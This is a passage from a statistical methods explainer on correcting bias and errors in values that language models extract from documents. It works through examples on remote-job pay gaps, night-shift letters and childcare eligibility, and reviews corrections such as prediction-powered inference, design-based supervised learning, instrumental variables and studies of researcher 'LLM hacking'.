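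A regression that controls for the cells takes a weighted average of these gaps. For cells of equal size, the weights are proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of remote jobs in the cell. The cell with the most remote jobs counts about 14 times as much as the cell with the fewest under the employers' labels, and 22 times as much under the model's labels. The ratio rises because the model misses some remote jobs, which makes them look even rarer in cells where they are already rare.

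The result mixes two averages, the gap for remote jobs and the gap that on-site jobs would have if they became remote. Słoczyński proved in 2022 that the smaller group's average gets the larger weight. Remote jobs are 13.4% of the postings, but their average gets 81% of the weight, or 92% with the model's labels. About a fifth of the bias comes from this shift in weights.

Averaging Farahat's corrected cells over remote jobs gives a gap of about 13%, and averaging them over on-site jobs gives about 22%. Someone deciding whether more jobs should go remote needs the second figure, which the regression coefficient understates. Both figures are effects of remote work only if the remote and on-site jobs within a cell are otherwise comparable, which is a strong assumption for head offices and shops.

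### Subtracting the measured error

In the general method, a researcher first computes the result for all documents from the extracted values. The researcher then computes it twice on a random sample with reference labels, once from the extracted values and once from the labels. The first sample result minus the second estimates the bias, which the researcher subtracts from the result for all documents.

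Suppose the city wants to know what share of 10,000 employers' letters mention night shifts. The extractor says "yes" for 20%. Staff read 200 random letters:

| | Staff: yes | Staff: no |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor: yes | 38 | 6 |
| Extractor: no | 16 | 140 |

In this sample the extractor finds 44 letters (22%) and the staff find 54 (27%), so the extractor's share is 5 points too low. Adding 5 points to the extractor's overall share of 20% gives a corrected share of 25%. This is more reliable than the staff's 27% because the sample happens to contain slightly too many letters that the extractor marks "yes" (22% compared with 20% overall).

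Let W be the extracted value, X the reference label, N the number of all documents and n the number in the sample. If n is small compared with N, the variance of the corrected share is about

Var(W)/N + Var(X − W)/n.

The corrected estimate has a variance of 0.16/10,000 + 0.1075/200, which gives a standard error of 2.4 points. An estimate from the staff's labels alone has a variance of Var(X)/n = 0.197/200 and a standard error of 3.1 points. Without the extractor, staff would have to read about 356 letters to match the precision of the corrected estimate.

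Running the model on more postings reduces only the first term, which is already tiny. Reducing the second term requires hand-checking more postings or using a better extractor. Farahat estimates that getting a standard error of 0.03 on the log pay gap for remote jobs takes about 1,500 hand-checked postings if the model's labels are good and 2,100 to 3,000 if they are weak, however many postings the model has labelled.

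The corrected estimate is more precise than one from the labels alone if Var(X − W) is clearly smaller than Var(X). For a yes/no feature with true share p, this means roughly that the extractor's error rate must be below p(1 − p), which is harder to achieve for rare features than for common ones. If only 2% of parents work nights, p(1 − p) is about 2%, but an extractor with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity misclassifies about 5% of parents. The corrected estimate then has 2.5 times the variance of the estimate from the labels alone.

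A weight solves this problem. The estimate becomes

share in the labels + λ × (extracted share overall − extracted share in the sample).

Setting λ = 1 gives the corrected share above, and λ = 0 uses the labels alone. The best λ is about Cov(X, W)/Var(W). In the letters it is 0.76, which gives 25.5%. In the 2% case it is 0.27, and the variance is 23% lower than with the labels alone. Duan and Pelger, in *Inference with AI-Generated Covariates*, prove a more general version for regressions and for several extractors at once. In their simulations, giving three biased extractors full weight produced intervals about three to four times as wide as those from the labels alone, while well-chosen weights made the intervals about 30% narrower than those from the labels alone.

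They also tested the method on real headlines, to see whether good news about a company predicts its share returns in the following month. Four GPT models with three prompts each produced 12 sets of labels, and the 12 uncorrected coefficients ranged from 0.083 to 0.226. One of the two researchers then labelled 11,889 headlines, which covered 5% of the observations, without seeing the models' answers. Those labels alone gave a coefficient of 0.56, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 1.15. The weighted combination gave 0.31, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.61. This second interval is half as wide as the first, but it contains all 12 uncorrected coefficients, so it doesn't rule any of them out.

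A share can also be corrected with the extractor's sensitivity and specificity:

true share = (extracted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This formula, from Rogan and Gladen (1978), suits a sample that deliberately oversamples "yes" cases, as long as the two error rates carry over to the population. Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* describes how the job site used the formula to decide where to improve its matching of people to jobs. A language model classified about 4,000 records and found that information already in the system could fix 56.4% of certain poor recommendations. People checked about 100 records and found that the model had a sensitivity of 73.5% and a specificity of 77.8%. The corrected share was 66.6%, with an interval from 47.9% to 85.3%. If the 100 records were a random draw, the human labels alone would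 have given an interval about half as wide. The model was wrong about a quarter of the time, which is above the p(1 − p) of 22%, where p is the corrected share.

### Variants of the correction

Statisticians have developed several versions of this idea. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) recounts that work on *post-prediction inference* showed in 2020 that treating predicted outcomes as observed can bias both coefficients and their standard errors. Post-prediction inference models how true outcomes relate to predicted ones, so it depends on that model being right. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and co-authors introduced in 2023, measures the bias directly and needs no model of the errors. The calculation for the letters is the simplest case of this second method.

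*Design-based supervised learning*, by Egami and co-authors (also 2023), gives every document a corrected value. For documents that nobody checked, this is the extracted value. For checked documents it is

extracted value + (reference label − extracted value) / chance of being checked.

Each letter had a 1 in 50 chance of being checked, so a checked letter that the extractor missed gets the value 0 + 1 × 50 = 50, and a checked false alarm gets 1 − 50 = −49. The sum over all letters is 2,000 + (16 − 6) × 50 = 2,500, or 25% of 10,000, as before. The formula also allows some documents to have a higher chance of being checked than others, as long as the researcher knows every document's chance and none is zero.

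This permits *active sampling*, in which people check the documents where the extractor is most likely to be wrong. Those errors can be predicted from the model's stated confidence or from disagreement between models. When Duan and Pelger simulated extractors that failed only on extreme documents, the ideal choice of documents and weights made intervals 62% narrower than using the labels alone. A realistic version, which had to learn where the errors were from 125 labels, made intervals only 10% narrower, and they contained the true value 88% of the time instead of 95%. In Farahat's simulations, choosing the postings well cut the variance by 21% to 42% with the weak label and by 6% to 19% with a better one. Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the models share, as with the covenants that four extractors missed. The estimate is still unbiased as long as documents on which the models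 agree have some chance of being checked.

Wang and Li asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to classify news sentences, online comments and reports of protests by giving the probability of each category instead of a single label. The probabilities gave smaller errors than single labels in only five of nine comparisons without correction, but in all nine after correction with human labels. Using probabilities reduced the typical error by 3% to 21% with the simple correction, but by only 1% to 4% when another model learned from the human labels how to adjust the predictions.

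The same experiments show that a correction can make results less accurate. For the protest reports, all three models' uncorrected results had smaller typical errors than any of the corrected ones. The models' bias on these reports was small, and the correction added noise because it relied on a sample of only 450 labels. A researcher without the full set of human labels can't know in advance that the bias is small.

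The researcher shouldn't measure the extractor's bias with the same labels used to improve the prompt. The extractor will make fewer errors on those documents than on the rest, so the correction will be too small. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* recommends keeping the hand-labelled documents for the two purposes strictly separate. Duan and Pelger offer a way to use the same documents for both. The researcher splits them into several parts, tunes the prompt on all parts but one, and measures the errors on the part left out.

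### "LLM hacking" and the cost of a correction

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often extracted labels lead researchers to a wrong conclusion. The researchers took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, such as judging whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models, GPT-4o and others from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, produced 13 million labels using several prompts for each task. The researchers tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones, once with human labels and once with each model's labels.

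A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference where the human labels didn't, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction. The overall risk is the average of the error rates for hypotheses with and without a real difference. This risk ranged from 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest, compared with 53% for random labels. GPT-4o's labels showed a false difference in 26% of the cases without a real one. Where a real difference existed, they missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time.

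"Hacking" refers to the freedom to try different models and prompts until the result looks right. Using only the configurations in the study, a researcher could have produced a statistically significant result for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, and a significant result in the wrong direction for 68% of those where one did. Honest researchers face the same variation between configurations without knowing it. Wording the prompt more carefully barely changed the risk.

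These rates depend on treating the human result as the truth. Many errors occurred where the human labels gave a p-value near 0.05, where two equally good sets of human labels could also disagree. The models are also now old. Risk fell as models improved, but only slowly among the largest, from 36.6% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 31.6% for the 70-billion-parameter one.

Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the risk. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones, without a statistical correction, left the false positive rate at 30% or more. An active-sampling correction with 100 human labels reduced it to about the intended 5%. But the corrected analyses missed more real differences, by up to 60 percentage points. Uncorrected analyses find more real differences partly because their intervals are too narrow, which leads them to report more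 differences, real or not.

Human labels alone did best on average, and 1,000 of them reduced the overall risk to about 20%. Small datasets helped lower that figure, because in some tasks the 1,000 labels covered up to 70% of the documents. In theory, a well-weighted correction should be at least as precise as the labels alone when the sample is large. Wang and Li got a different result from the human-label finding, measuring errors in the coefficients instead of wrong conclusions. Every correction that used probabilities and learned from the human labels had a smaller typical error than the human labels alone. This was true for the two models from 2026 and for Qwen3-32B, which Baumann and colleagues had also tested.

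### When the reference labels are wrong

All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. Farahat's two readers agreed on only 67% to 73% of postings at first, mostly because they defined remote work differently. For example, they disagreed about jobs with some days at home. A written rule settled most cases. Some postings didn't say where the work takes place, so Farahat ran the correction twice, once using the employer's field for these postings and once counting them as on-site. The two estimates differed by only 0.002 on the log scale.

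Two coders also often disagree about whether a television advertisement tells a story. In *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025), Overgoor, Knight and Bart collected 14,164 human annotations of 10,489 advertisements. They show that a correction moves an estimate toward the result the human labels would give, which is too small if those labels contain random error. If the human ratings have a reliability ratio of 0.8, a perfect correction gives 80% of the true effect, and more ratings of the same quality don't help. The uncorrected estimates were sometimes closer to the truth than those based on human ratings, particularly for the features on which people disagreed most.

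A second rater offers a way out. Suppose W₁ = X + U₁ and W₂ = X + U₂ are two ratings of the same document. A researcher can use the second as an *instrumental variable* for the first, which means dividing one covariance by another:

Cov(W₂, Y) / Cov(W₁, W₂) = β Var(X) / (Var(X) + Cov(U₁, U₂)).

If the errors in the two readings are unrelated to each other and to the outcome, their covariance is zero and the instrumental variable estimate equals β. In the childcare example, true income had a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.25, so the ordinary slope was 80% of its true size. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.6, their covariance is 0.15, and the instrumental variable estimate is 1/1.15, or 87%, of β.

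For yes/no features, the same calculation overstates β even when the raters err independently, because the errors depend on the true value. The result is β divided by the first rater's sensitivity + specificity − 1. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the estimate is 18% too large.

Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, propose an instrumental variable that needs no human labels. They split the documents at random into two halves, match each document in one half with the most similar one in the other, and use the match's extracted value as the second reading. In their simulations with low noise and 20,000 documents, the typical error fell from 0.17 to 0.11, for a true coefficient of −2. With 5,000 documents, the typical error was 0.25, against 0.18 for an ordinary regression, because good matches were harder to find.

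The method assumes that errors in different documents are unrelated, but a language model that overlooks remote work in one long posting would probably overlook it in similar ones. When the researchers gave all documents a shared error, the correction reduced the typical error only from 1.01 to 0.92. The method also defines the true value as the model's average answer for a given text, so it removes random variation between answers but not consistent misreadings.

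The Dawid–Skene method, which did not detect the shared errors in the covenant data, works if the extractors' errors are independent. For a yes/no feature, three extractors can produce eight patterns of answers, such as yes–yes–no. The pattern frequencies add up to 100%, so any seven determine the eighth. This gives seven equations with seven unknowns, which are the true share and two error rates for each extractor. Solving them gives the true share, as long as each extractor outputs "yes" more often for true cases than for false ones.

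Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*, reject the assumption that language models make errors independently. They cite a comparison of 349 models by Kim and co-authors, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. The more accurate models had more similar errors. Dell and Rambachan found the same problem in labels for congressional bills and for speeches on immigration. For two prompts given to the same model, the evidence against independence was 3 to 20 times the threshold for statistical significance. Mistakes in the human labels, which served as the truth in this test, would also make models look wrong together, so they may account for part of the correlation.

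Chen and co-authors (2026) propose a less ambitious method. They assume the errors are correlated and set a limit on how strongly, based on how the models behave in standard tests, which gives a range instead of a single number. A researcher can also report how correlated the errors would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Dell and Rambachan still prefer a small sample that experts have labelled carefully using a detailed written rule.

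### What a correction can't do for one person

From the corrected share of 25%, the city can work out how many parents work nights but not which ones. By the rates in the sample, about 270 of the 2,000 "yes" labels and 820 of the 8,000 "no" labels are wrong, and the correction changes none of them. If night work entitles parents to extra hours of childcare, the city would mistakenly refuse those hours to about 820 parents. The corrected value of 50 for a missed letter makes the total right but isn't a meaningful value for the parent who sent it. Likewise, Sondhi's matrix corrects a hazard ratio but not the patients' records.

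Correcting the individual records takes far more reading than correcting an estimate. Farahat's audit needed 650 postings to estimate the pay gap, but to find the individual remote jobs, someone would have to read all of the roughly 7,100 postings that have a flag or a keyword for remote work. Up to 250 remote jobs could still be among the other 28,500 postings.

Extractors can instead leave doubtful fields blank, which helps if those are the fields they would get wrong. In the test on North Carolina voters, pyethnicity chose its blanks better than Claude Haiku 4.5, which left out Black voters more often than White or Hispanic ones. If blanks led to delays, Black applicants would wait more often. A model's stated probability can help identify doubtful cases, but not for every category. Wang and Li compared the probabilities for news sentences with the judgements of five people. More of the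 five agreed with a "factual" or "opinion" label when its probability was higher, but there was no such pattern for "mixed".

A blank field is only useful if someone then looks for the answer, and the original document may not contain it. About half of the remote postings that Farahat's model missed don't state where the work takes place, so rereading them wouldn't help. The location field did help, because postings that list only "United States" there are remote 98.6% of the time by the employers' labels. A rule based on this raised the share of remote jobs found from 45% to 72%. Similarly, the tax office's record could supply a parent's income. When the document does contain the answer, it matters who rechecks it. Letting a model retry didn't reduce the undetected errors in Nandula's test on company filings. In May and colleagues' study of cancer letters, having a person resolve the passages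 that the model had flagged fixed almost all the errors.

Human review can also concentrate on cases near the cut-off, where a small error can change the decision. If the extractor's errors in income are never larger than 5%, the city only needs to check families with an extracted income between €1,900 and €2,100, because every wrong decision at the €2,000 limit will be among them. For the stroke score, staff could check all patients with an extracted score of 1 or 2. They would catch a missed diagnosis of high blood pressure in a 68-year-old man whose true score is 2, but not a missed stroke in a 60-year-old man, because it lowers his score from 2 to 0. This kind of review is reliable only when errors are small. When a parent's fortnightly pay of €1,150 was extracted as monthly income, the result was €850 below the limit. Staff would find that payslip only if they also checked a random sample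 of all files.
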